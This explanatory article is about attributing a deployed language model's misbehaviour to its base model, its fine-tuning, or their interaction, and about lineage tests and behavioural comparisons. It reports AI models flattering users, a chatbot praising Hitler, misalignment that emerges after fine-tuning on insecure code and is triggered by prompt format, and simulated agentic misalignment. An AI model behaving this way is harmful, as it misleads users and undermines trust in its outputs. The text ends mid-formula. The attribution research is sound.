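# Tracing whether a deployed model's misbehaviour comes from the base model or from fine-tuning

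## What does it mean for misbehaviour to come from the base model or from fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. By the time a customer uses one, more than one organisation has usually trained it. The first trains a general-purpose model, called the base model. A second trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and builds a product on the result. If the product gives dangerous advice or flatters its users into bad decisions, somebody has to work out where the fault came from. It may already have been in the base model, fine-tuning may have introduced it, or each may have contributed something that was harmful only in combination with the other.

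Methods for telling these cases apart range from testing the models side by side to comparing their internal numbers. They all require an agreed definition of "the fault came from the base model", because the everyday meaning is too vague to test.

### From pretraining to product

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the chain with a healthcare app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's developer fine-tunes it on datasets from two unrelated hospitals. At least four parties have then contributed to the finished model, and nobody can tell by looking at it who contributed what.

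The supplier first pretrains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model contains a great deal of information but is poor at following requests, so the supplier usually gives it further training, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant. A downstream developer takes the model after post-training, or sometimes before it, and fine-tunes it for a particular job. The developer then deploys the model by wrapping it in software, adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) and opening it to customers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) traces a similar sequence for copyright law and adds a final stage in which developers rate the model's outputs and keep adjusting it after release. An investigator therefore needs the version that misbehaved,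 which may no longer be the version on sale.

Who can inspect a model and its training data depends on how the supplier releases it. Some suppliers publish both the model and information about its training data. Others publish only the model, which Lee and colleagues call "semi-closed". A developer who downloads such a model can inspect all its weights without learning what text it was trained on. Other suppliers keep the model on their own servers and sell fine-tuning as a service, so the downstream firm may never hold a copy of the model it fine-tunes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the supplier in this arrangement as providing the model and computing power, and the downstream firm as providing the data and expertise.

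*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how little a firm can see of the chain beyond its contractual partners. System prompts are a simple example. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a firm whose model starts to show bias against some group cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, a prompt another firm added earlier, or both. It makes sense to hold the prompts fixed or remove them before blaming any firm's training.

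Researchers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained, as *Position* (2025), a paper on testing such models, does. For tracing the origin of misbehaviour, the downstream developer's sense is more useful. In that sense, the base model is whatever model the developer started from, including any assistant training it had already received. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, has its readers start from an "instruct" model, which has already been trained to follow instructions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found large family trees in which fine-tunes descend from other fine-tunes. Even when misbehaviour came from the base model, there may therefore still be a question of whether it began in that model's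 own fine-tuning or in an earlier model.

### What training changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights as it processes a piece of text, so they differ from one prompt to the next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Engineers choose the data and the procedure that produce the weights. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so reading the training code will not settle where a fault came from.

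Four abbreviations cover most fine-tuning:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.
- In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.
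- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way of doing any of these. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small low-rank change to add to them. Anyone who has that change as a separate file can take it off again and recover the base model.

All of these build on what the base model can already do. According to *What Broke & Why*, RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as eliciting and formatting ability more than teaching it. But misbehaviour depends mostly on what a model tends to do, and fine-tuning can change that a lot. A fault can therefore come from fine-tuning even if the base model already had the ability behind it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train eleven copies of the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on survey answers, with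 a different mix of Democratic and Republican opinion for each copy. Among answers that matched one party's majority view, the share matching the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies.

### Four possible answers

To ask what caused a behaviour is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply this to training. For them the effect of a training stage S is the gap between how the finished model behaves and how it would have behaved if the updates from that stage had never occurred:

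effect of S = (behaviour of the actual model) − (behaviour of the model trained without S)

Testing the deployed model gives only the first of those two quantities. To get the second, researchers must either estimate it or retrain the model without that stage, which is the benchmark Zhang and colleagues use.

When one organisation supplies the base model and another fine-tunes it, an investigator can replace either part, by giving the same base model different fine-tuning or by applying the same fine-tuning to a different base model. If the investigator also tests the base model alone, there are four possible answers. The behaviour is *inherited* if the base model already showed it and fine-tuning left it in place. It is *elicited* if the base model could produce it but rarely did, and fine-tuning made it common. It is *introduced* if fine-tuning taught it to a base model that had no measurable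 tendency towards it. It is an *interaction* if it needs both this base model and this fine-tuning, so that replacing either one removes it.

| Answer | Base model by itself | Same base, other fine-tuning | Other base, same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Misbehaves | Still misbehaves | Stops, unless the other base has the same fault |
| Elicited | Misbehaves rarely | Misbehaves rarely | Depends on whether the other base has the same tendency |
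| Introduced | No measurable tendency | Does not misbehave | Still misbehaves |
| Interaction | Usually little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

The rows of the table can overlap. If fine-tuning draws out a tendency that only this base model has, the case is both elicited and an interaction. Whether a base model has "no measurable tendency" also depends on how thoroughly it was tested. A base model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a set of that size, so more testing can change a finding of "introduced" to "elicited".

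Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, provides an example of elicitation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies two groups of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another), one early and one late, that contribute to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and looks for them in the pretrained model. Of the ten strongest heads in each group, seven early heads and nine late heads were the same in both models. The average effect of the early heads was more than twice as large after post-training, at 0.116 compared with 0.051. Post-training therefore strengthened a mechanism that the pretrained model already had. These results are about components, and don't establish how often the pretrained model would actually give way to a user.

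In the same comparison, the researchers had to write their questions as plain text for the pretrained model to complete, because a pretrained model has no chat format. They then gave the assistant matching wording to keep the comparison fair. Leaving out the fine-tuning can therefore change more than the suspected cause. A better baseline is clean fine-tuning, which uses the same method and the same amount of data but replaces the suspect examples with harmless ones.

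### A worked example

Suppose a deployed model misbehaves in 20% of tests. An investigator trains three comparison models, using clean fine-tuning data and a reference base model from a different supplier.

| Invented rates of misbehaviour | Clean fine-tuning | Suspect fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference base model | 1% | 2% |
| Suspect base model | 1% | 20% |

The deployed model is 19 percentage points worse than the combination with nothing suspect in it. How much of that belongs to the base?

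The misbehaviour attributed to the base model can depend on which component we swap first. With a clean base model and clean fine-tuning, the misbehaviour rate is 1%. If we swap in the suspect base model first, the rate stays at 1%, and the suspect fine-tuning then raises it to 20%. This attributes 0 percentage points to the base model and 19 to fine-tuning. If we swap in the suspect fine-tuning first, the rate rises to 2%, and the suspect base model then raises it to 20%. This attributes 1 point to fine-tuning and 18 to the base model. In a legal dispute, the base model's supplier could put its contribution at 0 points and the developer could put it at 18, and both calculations would be correct.

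They can disagree this much because most of the excess misbehaviour appears only when both suspect parts are present. If the two effects added up, the deployed model would misbehave in 1 + 0 + 1 = 2% of tests. The other 18 points come from the combination. Epidemiologists call this interaction, and their reporting guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that whether an interaction is found can depend on whether separate risks are expected to add or multiply. The choice makes no difference here because multiplying also predicts 2%.

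One way to divide the 19 points is the Shapley value, which *Local Shapley* (2026) describes as a contributor's average marginal contribution over all possible coalitions. With two contributors, this is the average of what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The base gets (0 + 18) / 2 = 9 points and the fine-tuning gets (1 + 19) / 2 = 10. The shares add up to the total by design. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), which uses the method to credit the people whose data went into image generators, traces it to cooperative game theory in 1953 and says that an exact answer requires 2ⁿ trained models for n contributors, so two contributors need four models and five would need 32. The Shapley value splits the 18 shared points equally for fairness, and no experiment could show that nine of them really came from the base.

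The split also depends on the reference model, even when the deployed model stays the same. Suppose we use a different reference model, also invented, that misbehaves in 1% of tests after clean fine-tuning and in 15% after the suspect fine-tuning. The base model's share is then 0 or 5 percentage points depending on the order, with an average of 2.5, and the fine-tuning's share averages 16.5.

*Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) discusses a well-known medical example of this, phenylketonuria. The disease causes intellectual disability and requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so the genes account for virtually all the difference between people who develop the disease and people who don't. The disease therefore looks purely genetic, although a change of diet prevents it. Similarly, if nearly every base model on the market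 misbehaved after fine-tuning on some dataset, the dataset would look like the whole cause. Reporting results for several reference models is the obvious precaution.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this kind of two-by-two experiment on real models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question sway the answer. Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.028 when they were grouped by dataset. Both separations are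 weak, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. Still, the same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that outside developers had fine-tuned.

Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another, although nothing else had changed. A gap like the hypothetical one between 1% and 2% would therefore mean very little unless each figure were an average over several training runs.

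### What changed, what caused it, who is to blame

People who argue about a misbehaving model often confuse three questions: what changed, what caused the behaviour, and who is to blame. Comparing the base model with the adapted model shows what changed, but fine-tuning changes many things that have nothing to do with the fault. Finding the cause requires a counterfactual, as in the two-by-two table. Blame depends on what the people involved knew or should have known, which no model contains.

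Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, distinguishes the last two with the example of a forest so wet that a fire needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either is missing, there is no fire, so each is fully a cause. *The causal pie model* makes the same point with a house light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source. Each of the five is 100% necessary, for a total of 500%. In the invented example, replacing the base model removes 18 of the 19 excess points (95%), and replacing the fine-tuning removes all of them (100%). A supplier who proves that the fine-tuning was necessary therefore hasn't shown whether the base model was also necessary.

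Halpern also reviews a measure of degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one alone. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, each has responsibility 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch before one vote could change the result. If the outcome is "misbehaves in more than 10% of tests", the suspect base model and the suspect fine-tuning each have responsibility 1, whereas the Shapley value gave each roughly half the excess. The two methods measure different things, so anyone who quotes a percentage of responsibility should name the measure.

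*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines an agent's blame roughly as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given what it knew. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. Only the marksman with that rifle is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern also describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor caused the death but perhaps should not be blamed, unless the doctor ought to have known. A developer who fine-tunes on harmless-looking data, with no warning of how the base model will react, is in a similar position. Experiments on models can help establish the cause, but blame depends on test reports, warnings, contracts and the checks the law required of each party.

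### What an investigator can see

How much of this anyone can carry out depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into black-box (send prompts, read answers), grey-box (some internals, such as output probabilities, and fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box (full access to activations and training signals). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and logs. For tracing the origin of a fault, the useful divisions are these:

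| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Chat interface only | Counting how often the deployed model misbehaves, and comparing it with the base model if that is also open to the public |
| Output probabilities | Estimating how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear |
| Weights of both models | Comparing weights and activations, and giving the base model clean fine-tuning |
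| Intermediate checkpoints | Finding the point in training at which the behaviour appeared |
| Training data | Searching for the examples responsible, and applying the suspect fine-tuning to a reference model |

Filling in the whole two-by-two table requires training data as well as the weights. Someone with both models but no training data can give the suspect base model a clean fine-tune, but cannot repeat the suspect fine-tuning on a reference model, which is the result needed to distinguish an introduced fault from an interaction. A supplier can help without handing over its weights. Charnock and colleagues count sampling from earlier checkpoints as black-box access, and an outsider can fine-tune a model through an interface.

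*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or model internals from the leading companies. Most releases also come without intermediate checkpoints, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes. Modern post-training often interleaves its methods, so there may be no clean boundary between stages to test. Liu and colleagues point out that even a full set of checkpoints from one training run cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited, because each stage starts from what the previous stage produced. They trained models along five different sequences to get round this.

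Companies see more than outsiders do, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete visibility. The supplier typically has the checkpoints and the developer has the fine-tuning data. A complete test therefore requires both to cooperate, even though they are on opposite sides in a dispute over fault.

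## How can an investigator tell which base model was used?

An investigator must identify the base model before comparing the deployed model with it. An investigator who picks the wrong one will find differences everywhere, and may blame the developer for a fault that the real base model already had. The investigator must identify the exact model, not just its family. If the developer started from a supplier's chat assistant and the investigator tests the pretrained model behind it, the effects of the supplier's post-training will look like the developer's work.

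Often there is no reliable record of the base model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. It cites an earlier finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models there had no documented parentage. Uploaders can name a base model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

### The Cursor case

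In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. Within hours, VentureBeat reported, a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own machine and read the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source*, 2026). Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through a hosting company, Fireworks AI.

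Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder instead gives the quarter as a share of pretraining. By eWeek's account, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. The ratio can matter legally, because EU guidelines use a compute threshold to decide when a developer who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. But it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour came from each company. Even fine-tuning that uses little compute can change behaviour a lot, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with political survey answers showed.

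Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dated the same month, does name Kimi K2.5. It describes continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning that updated all the weights, so there is no separate LoRA file to remove. Cursor later said that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. An outsider who wants to know whether a fault in either model came from Moonshot's base model can now download Kimi K2.5 and test it.

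This came out because a name leaked. Cursor had blocked that kind of interception on its previous model, and the developer who found the name thought the missing block was probably an oversight. Without such a leak, an investigator has to rely on evidence from the models themselves.

### Testing the weights

A supplier sets a network's weights at random before training starts. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models could have started from separate sets of random weights. If that is very unlikely, either one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

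Their test relies on the order of hidden units, the individual components inside a layer. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's outputs. When two companies train models independently, we therefore have no reason to expect unit 7 in one to resemble unit 7 in the other. But fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them, so unit 7 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 7 in its base model.

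This gives a simple way to calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if the models were independent. We make 99 copies of the first model, each with its units shuffled differently, and measure how similar the original and each copy are to the second model. If the models are independent, the original is no more likely than any of the copies to be the most similar, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If it does rank first, the p-value is 0.01.

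Going much lower would take a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version:

1. Within one layer, pair each unit of model A with a unit of model B, choosing the pairs that give the greatest total similarity.
2. Measure how close the result is to pairing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the gap between the two positions in each pair.
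3. Convert r into a p-value. With four units, a perfect match would happen by luck once in 24 times. With thousands of units, luck is practically ruled out.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers using Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms.

They tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, which make 210 pairs. The test picked out all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama. Its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training, and the test still identified it easily. Most fine-tuning is much lighter than that, but Cursor's was heavier, at about 300% of the base's compute by Robinson's figure. The Llemma result therefore doesn't show that the test would work on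 a model like Composer 2.

Shared training data did not cause false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random starting weights, and the p-values were not significant at any point. They also built a version of the test for models with different architectures. This version does not guarantee an exact p-value, but it can compare individual layers, and they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

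Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, take a different route. For each block of the network they multiply its output and input weight matrices to get one square matrix, M. Training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix in every model they examined, related or not, so that part is no evidence of ancestry. They subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its width and I is the identity matrix. The remainder R is specific to one lineage. The lineage score is the average similarity of the remainders across the two models' blocks, and is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. On two benchmarks of small models, totalling 97 pairs, the score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to LLaMA-2. The method declares two models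 related if they score higher than every independent model in a comparison set, so a larger set can provide stronger evidence. With seven independent models, the p-value can't be below 1/8.

Both methods read a model's weights in bulk, but Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples only 100–300 MB of a model that would take about 15 GB to download, and compares the sample with a library of known base models. They regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so it reports a parent only at an estimated probability of 90% or more and labels anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive. It identified the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models with documented parents, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. A tool with a true false-positive rate of 2% would have a more than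 10% chance of making no errors in 107 independent comparisons.

The tool is less reliable when the candidate base models are closely related or the model was built in an unusual way. Some fine-tunes match two versions of Mistral-7B equally well, so an investigator would have to test both as possible bases. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by enlarging a 32-layer model to 48 layers, even though its parent is known. Some changes to a model's weights prevent some of these tests from detecting the base model, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

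A model may also have several parents. Developers often merge models by averaging their weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the proportions from their samples. For Monarch-7B, whose published recipe was 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the list of candidates. When they left another model's true parent off the list, the calculation attributed 44% of that model to one of its grandparents.

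### Which model came first?

The tests above measure similarity, which is the same in both directions, so they can link two models without showing which is the parent. This matters when tracing a fault, because a fault can pass only from parent to child.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that recovers whole family trees of models from their weights. MoTHer uses the distance between two models' weights to decide which models to link, and the number of extreme values among the weights to decide which came first. In the trees that Ogawa and colleagues built for testing, weight distance alone recovered every link, but not which model in each pair came first.

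Their own method finds the direction without looking at weights. It needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and its descendants tend to keep that increase. Suppose a developer trains a model on maths problems and then trains the result on translation. Compared with its parent, the final model has improved on one task, translation. Compared with its grandparent, it has improved on two. Compared with a sibling that learned summarisation instead, it is better at translation and worse at summaries. A true parent is therefore a model from which exactly one task has improved and none has got worse, which gives this score for each possible parent:

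score = largest increase − max(second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease)

In an invented example, if translation rises by 0.8 and nothing else changes, the score is 0.8. If maths also rises by 0.9, as it would from the grandparent, the score is only 0.1. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 trees of seven or nine models. It found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, and 56% with similar examples that no model had trained on. Guessing would get about 17% in a seven-model tree. The method must be given the root of the tree and a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks, and it assumes that no model is missing. Even under those conditions it gets about one parent in four wrong, so dated training records would be much better evidence of which model came first.

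### Testing from the outside

An investigator who has only a chat interface must compare outputs instead, which is less reliable. Code Llama was built from Llama 2, but in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, its next-token predictions were further from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were.

Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, trained classifiers on models' responses and matched eight of ten fine-tuned models to the right base. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a simpler statistical test. They send the same short random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and control models that are not the suspect's ancestors, and compare only the next token each model produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it descends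 from that parent.

The test doesn't require weights or probabilities from any of the models. On two benchmarks covering more than 600 models, it detected 80–90% of true descendants using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90–95% of the models it flagged as descendants were correctly identified.

Using more prompts made false accusations more common, even though it normally makes a statistical test more trustworthy. With enough data, the test also detects the weaker resemblance between models trained on similar text. The choice of controls matters even more. If the suspect is a medical model and the controls are all general-purpose, any other medical model will look like its parent. When Nikolić and colleagues drew just four controls at random from their more varied benchmark, over 90% of the positive verdicts were wrong.

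Deployment can also complicate the comparison, because switching from raw text to a chat format can by itself change the next token. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) avoid this problem in *Stemma* by using multiple-choice questions. They select 40 questions that the possible parent gets wrong consistently and confidently, in a way that an unrelated model does not. They then rotate the order of the options and count how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model agreed on 10. Selecting the questions requires the possible parent's output scores, but the suspect model only has to return text.

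Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Its AUC, the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was 0.967. The next-token test's AUC on the same pairs was 0.556, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When every model received raw text, however, the next-token test scored 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Much of Stemma's advantage therefore comes from handling different prompt formats, which an investigator of a deployed product will usually have to do.

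A 1% error rate is still a problem when there are many candidates. Suppose an investigator compares a deployed model with 100 possible bases, one of which is right. About one of the 99 wrong candidates will match by accident, and the right one has an 88% chance of matching, so the investigator should expect slightly more false matches than true ones on average. The *Stemma* paper warns against using its scores as the only basis for attribution. The scores are more useful for checking a base that someone already suspects for other reasons, or for deciding which company to ask for its records.

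### Learning from another model's outputs

A developer can also train a model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation. If the imitator started from its own random weights, it shares no weights with the model it copied, even if the two behave very much alike. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, and Thakur and Khoury found that their distilled models scored near zero. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible" to every method that works from weights.

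A negative weight test may give the right answer in a licence dispute over copied weights. It is not enough for tracing misbehaviour, because it rules out shared weights at best, and a model can also pick up a fault by imitating another model it does not descend from.

A positive weight test can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A on answers written by model B, which flatters its users, and A learns to do the same. The weight test will correctly identify A as the base, and testing the original A will show that it didn't flatter users before fine-tuning. An investigator could then correctly conclude that fine-tuning introduced the fault but miss that it began in B. The developer may not have been able to spot the problem by reading B's answers, since in some conditions a model can pass on a trait through data that look harmless, an effect called subliminal learning.

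Output tests can detect that a model was trained on another model's outputs, but they can't distinguish this from fine-tuning the other model's weights. The *Stemma* benchmark counts distilled models as relatives, so a high score could mean shared weights or imitation. If both models' weights are available, it helps to compare those as well as the outputs. A match in outputs without a match in weights suggests imitation or similar training data. To tell which, an investigator needs the developer's records of where the fine-tuning data came from, including the name and version of any model that generated it.

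## Can testing both models side by side show that the behaviour was already there?

Once an investigator knows which base model the developer started from, the most direct test is to give both models the same prompts and count how often each one misbehaves. If the base model misbehaves as often as the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning did not introduce the fault. If the base model does not misbehave, the result is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be too rare to show up in the test, or the prompts may not suit a model that has never learned to answer questions.

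### Ruling out the prompt

The developer of a product writes the system prompt and chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software around the model may also fetch documents for it to read or give it tools to use. Any of these can cause misbehaviour without a change to the weights.

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three lines that xAI found responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend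 people who are politically correct", and another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

The ablations matter because Elon Musk had announced an improved Grok days before the incident, so the timing could not rule out a change to the model. They show that the prompt lines were necessary, but not whether another model would have reacted the same way. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University pointed out that such models first learn from unfiltered online text, and said the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. The prompt change set off the incident, but the model still had to be capable of producing the posts.

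Prompts can also have effects that are much harder to notice. For *Position is Power*, researchers told six commercial models who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as propping up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information. In five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the user's identity when it was in the system prompt. Position may not explain the whole difference, because only the system prompt also instructed the model to stay true to the user's identity. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions. The researchers could set only the developer's part of the prompt, because the suppliers kept their own part hidden.

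Removing the system prompt before testing the two models can hide a fault that came from training, because the prompt may contain whatever triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless chat and insecure code. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the code it had trained on, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

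The investigator should therefore test both models twice, once with the full deployed prompt and once with a neutral one. If both misbehave only with the deployed prompt, the prompt is the likely cause. If only the adapted model misbehaves, and only with that prompt, the fault depends on both the fine-tuning and the prompt. The investigator should also replay any documents and tool results from the original incident, because a fresh search might return different ones.

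### Running the comparison

A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts before looking at any results. Include the ones from the incident, close variations and ordinary requests.
2. Collect many answers from each model at the temperature the product uses. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable next token, so a harmful answer that users see one time in five might never appear in the test.
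3. Shuffle the answers, hide which model wrote them and have the same grader score them all.
4. Repeat the test on a copy of the base model with clean fine-tuning.

The choice of prompts can change the result a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) discusses the first study of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. That study found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

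The grader is usually another language model. Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 answers and found only moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One grader gave identical scores 94% of the time when it repeated the scoring, so a grader can be very consistent and still disagree with another. Using the same grader for the base and fine-tuned models helps as long as it makes the same mistakes on both, which it may not do if one model writes tidy answers and the other rambles.

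The fourth step is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) similarly counts a change from the original model only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes harmless fine-tuning produces.

### How many answers are enough?

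Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Answers with no misbehaviour | Rates the test excludes |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

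Finding no misbehaviour in 1,000 answers therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%. By the same formula, it takes about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once. A product with a million conversations a day would produce that behaviour about 100 times a day.

Comparing two models takes more answers than finding a behaviour in one. An investigator needs about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Tests of AI agents are often much smaller because each run is long and expensive. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated workplace scenario 20 times per model. They considered this enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. A model that misbehaves in 5 of 20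 runs could have a true rate from about 11% to 47%.

When the behaviour is very rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 answers, we would expect three real cases in 30,000 answers. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would add about 300 false positives, so a person has to read everything it flags.

The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users send. A thousand answers to one question reveal very little about other questions, and much of the risk can come from a handful of unusual prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this pattern to estimate risks too rare to observe directly. For each prompt they measure p, the probability of the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

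score = −log(−log p)

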